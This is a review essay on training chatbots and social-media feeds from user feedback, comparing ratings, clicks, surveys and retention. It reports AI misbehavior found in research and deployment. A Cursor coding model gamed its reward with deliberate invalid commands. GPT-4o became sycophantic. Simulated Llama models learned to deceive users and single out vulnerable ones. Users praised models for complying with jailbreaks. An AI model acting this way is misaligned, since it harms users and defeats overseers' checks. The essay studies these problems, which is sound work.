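Users who never rate an answer may still react to it in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled the user messages after the opening request in 109 conversations. The conversations came from both LMSYS, a collection in which people mostly test chatbots, and WildChat, in which they mostly use them for everyday tasks. A message could contain praise or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting it, or asking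 for missing information. "That's wrong" is a stated signal, but a rephrased request is closer to a behavioral trace because the user is only trying to get a better answer.

More than half of the messages late in a conversation contained feedback, but praise was rare. Liu and colleagues used an AI model to find feedback, but the model missed nearly two thirds of it, and about 39 percent of what it flagged wasn't feedback.

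The praise was also a risky training signal. In LMSYS, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules, and users encouraged the chatbot when it complied. These users may have been satisfied, but a developer also has to consider other people.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They took conversations in which users had complained and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new replies, either from the original request alone or with the complaint included. They trained two small open models on the results. With WildChat data, the model Vicuna-7B gave these scores:

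| Training | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (longer, harder requests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New replies, without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New replies, with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Including the complaint improved results on short questions but worsened them on harder ones. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench requests are already explicit, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely. A simpler method, which promoted replies that drew praise and discouraged those that drew complaints, barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score.

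In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) got better results from complaints by using the replies that prompted them only as examples of what to avoid. GPT-4 labeled about 12 percent of nearly 89,000 ChatGPT conversations as showing dissatisfaction and 5 percent as showing satisfaction. DRIFT pairs each reply that disappointed a user with a new one from the model in training, which is given the complaint and an instruction to improve. It treats the new reply as the better one and trains the model to make it more likely relative to the original, then repeats the process with fresh replies from the updated model.

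A model with 7 billion parameters improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's replies with a reference model's, its win rate rose from 37.7 to 46.6 percent. Of those 9 points, 5 came from a preliminary round of training on 491 conversations in which a revised reply had satisfied a dissatisfied user. The total gain shrank to 3 points after correction for reply length. A rival method that used replies that had satisfied users as the better examples made the model worse, possibly because it relied on a fixed set of old replies.

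DRIFT doesn't check that the new reply is better than the old one. Both benchmarks also rely on AI judges, so the gains don't show that users would complain less.

### Reading by mouse and eye

Some signals require no decision from the user. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), 59 paid online workers asked chatbots about topics they chose. About ten times a second, software recorded the mouse's position and used a webcam to estimate where the worker was looking. In 695 comparisons, workers saw two replies side by side and said which they preferred.

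Models given only the text predicted these preferences correctly about 55 percent of the time, slightly better than guessing. A model that was also given mouse and gaze data reached 64 percent. Workers tended to spend longer on the reply they liked and to read further into it. Mouse data was more useful than gaze data, especially for long replies, which people had to scroll through.

The 64 percent is probably a little too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested on. Without that selection, the model scored 61 percent. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and answer questions about it, so they may have read more carefully than someone who just wants an answer.

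Chang and colleagues next trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences. An AI judge scored replies from 1 to 10, and the average improvement was 0.35 points when the predictions used mouse data and 0.12 when they used text alone. Training directly on the workers' stated choices raised scores by only 0.11. These results aren't clean evidence for behavior over stated preference, because only the predictions came with a level of confidence, which the training method could use to give clear preferences more weight.

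Human raters checked one of the eight models on 30 requests. They preferred its replies after training with mouse and gaze data, but not after training with text alone. Chang and colleagues warn that results like theirs could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

### Accepted and rejected code

Coding assistants seem to offer a clearer signal, since a programmer either accepts a suggestion or doesn't. In September 2025, the code-editor company Cursor released a new version of Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

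0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent. The company chooses that threshold, and with it how many unwanted suggestions a programmer should put up with for each useful one.

The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer bad ones to ignore.

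The system's designers still have to decide how to interpret a lack of response. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to building a similar system, describes a plugin that records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press the Tab key within 10 seconds. This rule treats a programmer who spends 12 seconds checking a long suggestion as having rejected it, and one who accepts it without reading as satisfied.

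Acceptance can also be a poor target. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first optimized its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It therefore also began to count how many accepted characters stayed in the code, a more demanding trace because the programmer has time to find mistakes. But an early version trained with reinforcement learning wrote overly long suggestions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

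For a related Copilot feature that suggests a programmer's next edit, GitHub took the training reward from an AI grader and used acceptance only in live tests. The November release showed suggestions 24.5 percent less often than the previous model and had a 26.5 percent higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted 4 to 5 percent fewer suggestions in total. They also hid suggestions 25.6 percent less often. A company maximizing accepted suggestions might have rejected this release, but some programmers had told GitHub that the feature was too eager, while others had asked for more suggestions.

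Cursor has since applied the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could use users' reactions to train and release a new version about every five hours. In a live test, Composer's edits were 2.3 percent more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.1 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. It also responded 10.3 percent faster, which may have pleased users regardless of the quality of its code.

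Composer found two ways to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, which avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this because it was tracking how often Composer edited code, and it changed the reward before the model stopped editing almost entirely. Meta's thumbs-up data had the opposite fault, since users seldom rewarded a clarifying question.

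## Social media feeds ranked by engagement and by user surveys

Social media companies have been choosing between behavioral traces and stated satisfaction for much longer than chatbot developers have. The longest record of experiments on this choice comes from their recommender systems, which select the posts or videos each person sees. Early recommender systems often relied on what people said, such as the star ratings Netflix collected. But users wouldn't rate every film they watched or post they read, so designers turned to signals like clicks and purchases, according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*.

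Most large platforms now rank posts mainly by predicted engagement. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarize a workshop with staff from seven platforms. They describe the core of a typical ranking score as a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × chance of a click + w₂ × chance of a like + w₃ × chance of a reply + …

The company chooses the weights and often adds hundreds of other terms, so a platform's "engagement-based" feed rarely ranks by engagement alone.

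### Three versions of a Twitter feed

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes a February 2023 survey of 806 Twitter users about tweets from their own feeds. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, which a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

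Participants rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. They also found those political tweets much angrier (by 0.75 standard deviations), and reading them made participants angrier (by 0.37).

Twitter's experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed. Time spent and stated preference therefore seem to conflict for political tweets, although the evidence on time comes from different users than the evidence on preference.

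Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed. From the 20 or so tweets each person had rated, they took the ten the person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's and contained less hostility between political camps.

But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The remaining tweets were less hostile toward the reader's own side but about as hostile toward the other side. The new feed also improved readers' feelings about their opponents no more than Twitter's did. A platform that simply switched to stated preferences might therefore give people a more pleasant feed that challenged them less.

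This result depends on a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter's algorithm had chosen. Users might welcome civil posts from opponents if the pool contained more of them. The researchers also tried breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward political opponents. That greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side, so adding a second ranking criterion may fix much of the problem.

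Participants also judged about 20 tweets in a row, so their ratings were momentary reactions that might change with longer reflection. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants approved of 56 percent of posts in a feed built from an interview about what they wanted, compared with 50 percent in the baseline feed. But interviewed participants rated both feeds lower than the control group did, perhaps because the interview had made them think harder about what they wanted.

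### Changing the feed and asking users

People generally use a feed less when a platform stops ranking it by engagement. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram tried a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 percent fewer tweets a day.

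In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised self-reported engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on well-being.

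The algorithm also led people to follow conservative activist accounts, which they kept following after switching back. A chronological feed is therefore an imperfect record of deliberate choices, because past recommendations helped determine which accounts are in it. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates their baseline.

Researchers have also tested feeds that platforms don't offer. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky over eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One group got a feed ranked by predicted engagement, another a chronological feed, and a third a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political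 content by about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it.

Participants' posting, liking and sharing hardly differed between the feeds. Yet after the election, people with the less toxic feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. Data on posts, likes and shares alone would not have shown this difference. Bluesky's users lean left, so the result may not carry over to other platforms.

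*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these field experiments, gave a less encouraging result. In the study, 9,386 people installed a browser extension that changed their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. Over six months, the researchers compared the platforms' usual rankings with five alternatives. They designed four to reduce political hostility, for example by promoting constructive posts. The fifth inserted news from credible sources to improve people's knowledge of the news.

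The alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations.

Use of X rose while reported experience fell. The experience score combines all the alternatives and isn't specific to X, so this doesn't prove that people who spent longer on X enjoyed it less. Most of the decline in experience came from two alternatives, one that added news and one that replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news upset people, or that the new posts displaced ones they valued.

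People answered the experience questions from memory of the previous two weeks. The researchers also placed single survey questions in the feeds, and *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own summary, reports no significant effects on those answers. The two kinds of survey covered different things, so the difference in results isn't necessarily due to faulty memory. But a platform using only one kind could have reached a different conclusion about the same feeds depending on which it chose.

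### Paying people to leave

Another approach is to have people stop using a platform and ask how they feel. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. All of them used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to leave it for $25 a week.

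The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27 percent of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They offered the others $25 to stay off for the first week, so that everyone would feel part of a study about deactivation. Afterward, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of the three answers than those who left for one week. The figure for Instagram was 0.041, but this was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. For comparison, they cite an average improvement of 0.27 from psychological interventions.

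These people had used the platform every day, and most felt no strong need to quit until someone paid them. Yet on average they felt slightly better without it, which is evidence against treating use as proof of benefit. But mood is only part of underlying value. A parent may reasonably put up with some anxiety to stay in touch with the other families at a school. The experiment also excluded people who wanted more than $25 a week to leave, and these people may have valued the platform most.

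The phones' usage records showed that participants spent most of the time they saved by deactivating Facebook, and all of the time they saved by deactivating Instagram, in other apps. The benefit therefore came mostly from switching apps rather than from spending more time offline. Earlier deactivation experiments had relied on people's own accounts of how they spent the time, which hadn't made this clear.

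Time away from a platform may also change how much people think it is worth. Two of the same economists had run a four-week Facebook deactivation experiment in 2018. Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* reports that the payment users wanted for staying off had fallen by 14 percent by the end. Some users may have missed Facebook less than they expected, and others may have found substitutes. The price they named at the start was therefore not a fixed measure of Facebook's value to them.

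People can also keep using a platform because everyone else is on it, rather than out of habit or temptation. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this among college students who used TikTok and Instagram. Economists usually value a product by asking how much someone would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that this measure is misleading when a popular product makes life worse for people who don't use it.

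Made-up numbers show the difference. Suppose that, compared with a world without TikTok, a student is $10 worse off when she and her friends all use it, but $50 worse off when her friends use it and she doesn't. Then

value of staying while her friends stay = −10 − (−50) = +40

value compared with no TikTok at all = −10

A TikTok user may refuse $30 to quit alone but be willing to pay up to $10 for the whole platform to disappear. Her daily visits are rational, but they don't show that TikTok is good for her.

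Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments in which the students' answers could have financial consequences. They found that both platforms had positive value by the usual measure but negative value once they counted the effects on non-users. They also report that large shares of each platform's active users would prefer that it did not exist. The finding may not hold for older people, whose friends are less likely to be on the same app.

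A student can delete her own TikTok account, but she can't choose a campus where nobody uses TikTok. Better recommendations wouldn't give her that option, and a survey about individual videos wouldn't show that she wanted it, because she might enjoy every video.

### Short-term use and long-term retention

Platforms care about retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, as well as about how much they do on each visit. Retention is also a behavioral trace, but it can move in the opposite direction from clicks or viewing time. Cunningham and colleagues collected three examples:

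| Change to the ranking | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users | About 0.4% more posts viewed after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a comparison group after three months |
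| YouTube began maximizing clicks and watch time together instead of clicks alone | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |

The first two reversals took far longer than Meta's seven-day tests of its AI characters. A company that judged these changes after a week or two would probably have kept the clickbait and the tabloid videos. The delay makes sense if people need many disappointing visits before they change their habits, or if, as in the two-selves model, a deliberate self eventually decides to stop opening a tempting feed.

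Retention is a better target than clicks, but it is harder to use. A company has to run many large, long experiments to learn how each weight in the ranking score affects retention, so in practice it can test only a small fraction of the possible combinations of weights. Estimates from ordinary usage records are more precise but biased, because people who click on different things also differ in other ways.

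Platforms have noticed that some actions predict retention better than others. Workshop participants thought that long comments, bookmarks and follows were more valuable than quick reactions. These traces require more effort or intention, which makes them a little more like statements. But retention has the weakness that Bursztyn and colleagues identified, since a student who feels trapped on TikTok will still come back every day.

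### Adding survey answers to the score

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop also used item-level surveys, which ask a user about a particular post or video. Few users see a given question, so companies train a model on the answers to predict how other users would have responded. The prediction becomes another term in the ranking score.

In 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it predicted users would call them "worth your time." Views of misinformation fell by 12 percent in a 15-day test. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention, but in 2024 the researchers knew of no clear public evidence of this association.

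Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked users one question about short videos: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" When Meta's earlier rules for guessing people's interests identified a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3 percent of the time. A model trained on the survey raised that to 63.2 percent.

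Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings increased by 5.4 percent, low ones fell by 6.8 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. Meta had trained the model to predict answers of this kind, so the better ratings are less surprising than the rise in engagement, which is stronger evidence that what people say and what they do needn't conflict. But the survey model only adjusted the existing ranking, so the test doesn't show what would happen if surveys replaced engagement in the ranking.

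The wording of the survey question matters a great deal. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three questions, each with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers. It tested whether adding a user's answer to their activity records improved predictions of whether they came back the next day.

| Survey answer added | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Whether the video was worth the user's time | 78.0% |
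| How well it matched the user's interests | 78.2% |
| How likely the user was to return for similar posts | 83.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. The researchers used it to predict how likely each person was to want to return for more videos like a given one. They boosted the video in the ranking if the probability was above 0.76, penalized it if the probability was below 0.38, and otherwise left the ranking unchanged. In a 14-day test, visits per user rose by just 0.03 percent, while "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6 percent.

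A survey question can be useful even if it doesn't predict visits, so the table doesn't show that "worth your time" is a useless question. A company that chooses questions by how well they predict visits loses much of the value of having evidence independent of behavior. Someone who can't stop watching clips might accurately say that she will be back tomorrow, but her answer wouldn't show whether she thought the clips were worth her time. The comparison also doesn't measure whether a question helps find videos that give users a reason to return. The interest question barely helped predict who would return, yet Meta reports that ranking by it improved retention.

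### The defense of engagement

The best argument for ranking by engagement is that, over the long run, users of engagement-ranked feeds consistently come back more than users of chronological ones (Cunningham, *Ranking by Engagement*, 2023). If the ranking only exploited momentary weakness, more of them should eventually leave. This is a serious objection to the view that engagement is merely temptation, though it doesn't account for users who stay because their friends do.

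Defenders also dispute that companies chase clicks at any cost. In Lawfare, writers with long experience of large platforms argue that companies use many other signals, and that a platform must stay healthy to last. The quality terms in Facebook's and YouTube's ranking systems support this argument. When Facebook switched people to a mostly chronological feed in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 percent, probably because the usual ranking had been filtering some of them out.

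Surveys also have serious problems. Meta calls its survey data "extremely sparse." One platform told the workshop that its predictions of users' survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, so they accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation. Surveys about a whole platform are even harder to use, because most ranking changes barely affect the answers. Broad measures such as well-being usually move by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Since leaving Facebook improved mood by only 0.060 standard deviations, a company can't expect to learn from a mood survey which of two similar feeds is better.

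People also give high marks too easily. Platform staff said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" was an easy standard to meet. YouTube responded with a scale on which four of the five options were positive, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding." Companies can also choose survey questions based on the answers they get. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

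Defenders of engagement ranking worry that a feed ranked by survey answers would fill up with worthy content that nobody reads. A user might sincerely call a long article on pension reform worth her time, then scroll past the next ten. A survey that measures only approval would miss this, but engagement logs would record it within minutes, which is a good reason to keep engagement in the ranking score.

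However, the evidence that people rate worthy content higher in surveys is mixed. When Stray and colleagues added credible news to people's feeds, participants reported worse experiences. The questions were about their time on social media in general, so they may still have approved of the individual articles. On Facebook Reels, the videos that the survey model promoted got more use, but Meta had asked about interest, and people are less likely to call a video interesting if it is merely respectable.

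Few people answer surveys, but most likes and comments also often come from a small share of users. A platform can show a survey to a random sample and give more weight to the kinds of people who seldom respond. It can't do this with settings that users have to find themselves. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72 percent of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35 percent left the counts hidden when Meta hid them by default.

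## Chatbots trained on user approval

Meta improved its short-video feed a little by adding survey answers to a ranking based mostly on behavior. But when OpenAI added users' ratings to ChatGPT's training in the spring of 2025, the model became so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. One difference is that a feed can only choose among existing posts, while a chatbot writes its own replies and can learn to write whatever users approve of. OpenAI also relied on momentary ratings, and users may give a thumbs-up to a pleasant but bad answer just as easily as they click on a misleading headline.

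### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

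A made-up example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose training uses the reward

reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × thumbs score

In a hypothetical example, an honest reply gets a main score of 0.8 and a thumbs score of 0.5, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. At first, only the main score counts. If a change shifts 0.2 of the weight to the thumbs score, the honest reply still scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change shifts another 0.2, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Either change would have passed a test on its own. These numbers are only illustrative, as OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

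Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required for a release measured sycophancy. It then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, comparing ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk with each new model at length before release, said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because it gave more weight to the good test results than to this vague objection, a decision it later called wrong.

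The live test was also partly circular. If a company trains a model to earn more thumbs-up clicks, a rise in those clicks shows that the training worked, but it is little evidence that the answers got better. Neither the standard tests nor the expert testers' impressions depended on users' approval. The standard tests weren't designed to detect sycophancy, but the testers' impressions did hint at the problem.

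By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. In its second account, it made more specific commitments to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good. OpenAI didn't explain in either account how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

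### Choosing a version by return visits

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later reported a behavioral trace from tests of the April update. Their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in live tests, users preferred the replies of a version known as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

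HH therefore won on a stated signal and on a trace, but flattery can raise both.

Choosing among versions by return visits also pushes a product toward whatever brings people back, even if nobody uses return visits in training. Suppose a company tests five versions, and return visits depend equally on how much good a version does (V) and on an unrelated attraction, such as flattery (X). If V and X are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the version with the most return visits will on average be 0.82 above the mean in both. If the company could observe V directly and choose by it, the chosen version would on average be 1.16 above the mean in V and at the mean in X. Repeating the selection by return visits with every update would increase both V and X further.

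The rollback only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, but chief executive Sam Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG to preserve its gains in math, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to the hospital and three died. The cases can't show how common such crises are or what part training on approval played in them. OpenAI's leaders also began getting puzzling emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, so the thumbs-up reward added in April can't fully explain the chatbot's effect on users.

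In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company added reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

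Return visits are a better target than time spent, because they don't penalize a chatbot for answering a question quickly. They are still a weak defense against sycophancy, since HH did well on them. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the newer and safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. A growth target gives the people choosing between versions a reason to prefer the one that brings users back, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI trained its models to do this.

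### Targeting the few users who reward bad answers

The year before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had produced a more alarming result in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from users simulated by language models. The conversations covered therapy-style talk, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions. In each round, the researchers trained the model toward conversations that received positive feedback and away from those that received negative feedback, then started again with the updated model.

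Llama had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost all of these conversations. Within a few rounds, it learned harmful behavior in all four situations. It encouraged users' harmful plans, deceived them about failed bookings, and agreed with their political views, however extreme. Williams and colleagues got similar results with a family of Google models, including one about three times as large.

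At this stage, every simulated user gave feedback that a model could exploit. That is unrealistic for therapy-style conversations, where many people would value a hard truth, so the researchers reduced the share of vulnerable users. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them and behave harmfully with them, while still treating the others appropriately.

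Training on user approval favors a model that gives harmful encouragement only to the users who approve of it. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice and two approve only of harmful encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice earns 98 approvals, while a model that can tell the users apart and gives each what they approve of earns all 100. A company watching the average would barely notice the difference, even though two people are getting advice that could seriously harm them.

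Existing benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem too, with the harmful models scoring about the same as the original. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training data, up to 75 percent of the total in some runs. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the benchmark scores, so a developer could have concluded that the problem had gone away. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations, but in the booking conversations it led the chatbot to replace open lies with subtler manipulation.

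The experiment shows what a model can learn if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do. The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and they call their setup for advice about risky choices unrealistic. They also gave the vulnerable users backgrounds that hinted at gullibility or dependence, although the result held without the explicit hints. Later studies of real people found that users do often approve of replies that serve them badly, as the experiment assumed. But the evidence from deployed chatbots is of general flattery, and none of the later studies discussed here tested whether a commercial model had learned to single out a vulnerable minority.

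### Training on hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest measurements of what happens when a company trains a commercial chatbot on approval. Users of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The heart is a momentary rating, like a thumbs-up, although Han and colleagues call it an implicit signal.

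Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were linked to later use. When the share of hearts in a new user's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of that person still being active in the second week were 8 percent higher. For thumbs-up clicks, the figure was 5 percent. The researchers adjusted for how much people had used the assistant on the first day, but people who give hearts may differ from others in many ways. The researchers don't report whether training on hearts made anyone more likely to stay.

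They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot in a live test, with at least a million user messages for each.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
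| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices, so they provide a kind of independent judgment, but people did not rate each reply. Safety scores also fell somewhat in both trained versions, partly because users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right.

The goodbyes came from users' tendency to show approval at the end of a conversation, which Meta also found among users of its AI characters. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get a heart. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still talking. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

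The side effects appeared in far more conversations than the extra approval did. Per million replies, the aggressive version received about 280 more hearts than the baseline, but about 21,000 more of its replies contained "bye." When very few people rate replies, training on their ratings still changes the replies everyone gets.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of replies that got a heart, so poor prediction wasn't the cause. OpenAI's HH had the opposite symptom from Meta's chatbot, encouraging people to keep talking. Training on approval pushes a chatbot toward whatever the moments that attract approval have in common, which doesn't always mean longer conversations.

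The moderate version is some evidence that a small amount of training on user approval can be acceptable. Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes from it, and its helpfulness fell only slightly. But its gain in hearts is uncertain, with a 95 percent range from about 1 to 19 percent even after a million messages, because hearts are so rare. The more visible change in both versions was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The researchers didn't ask those users whether they were better off with a more cheerful companion, though some may have been.

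### Agreeable advice after an argument

Heart reactions don't measure whether the people who gave them were well served. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared people's approval of an AI's advice with its effect on their judgment.

They first measured how readily 11 leading models side with the user. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them on average. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of actions involving deception, illegality or other harm.

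Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. With half of them, the AI endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and with the other half it disapproved. Afterward, participants answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

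Participants who talked with the agreeable AI felt more strongly that they were right, by about 1 point, and were less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. Yet they rated the AI's replies 9 percent higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13 percent more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Participants often described it as "objective" or "fair." A company choosing by either quality ratings or intended return visits would have picked the agreeable AI.

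This experiment alone can't show that the agreeable AI misled people, because nobody outside the conflict had judged who was in the wrong, and some participants may have owed no apology. The other two experiments used four situations in which the Reddit community had blamed the person asking. Participants imagined themselves in one of these situations, and agreeable responses made them feel more in the right by 1.5 to 2 points. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75 percent of those who had read a critical response apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an agreeable one.

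None of the experiments had a neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Part of the difference may therefore come from people disliking criticism rather than liking flattery, although a company choosing between an agreeable model and a critical one would see the same result. The researchers also measured everything right away. They recorded what people intended to do, but not whether anyone later apologized, came back to the AI, or thought less of its advice.

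### High ratings and later regret

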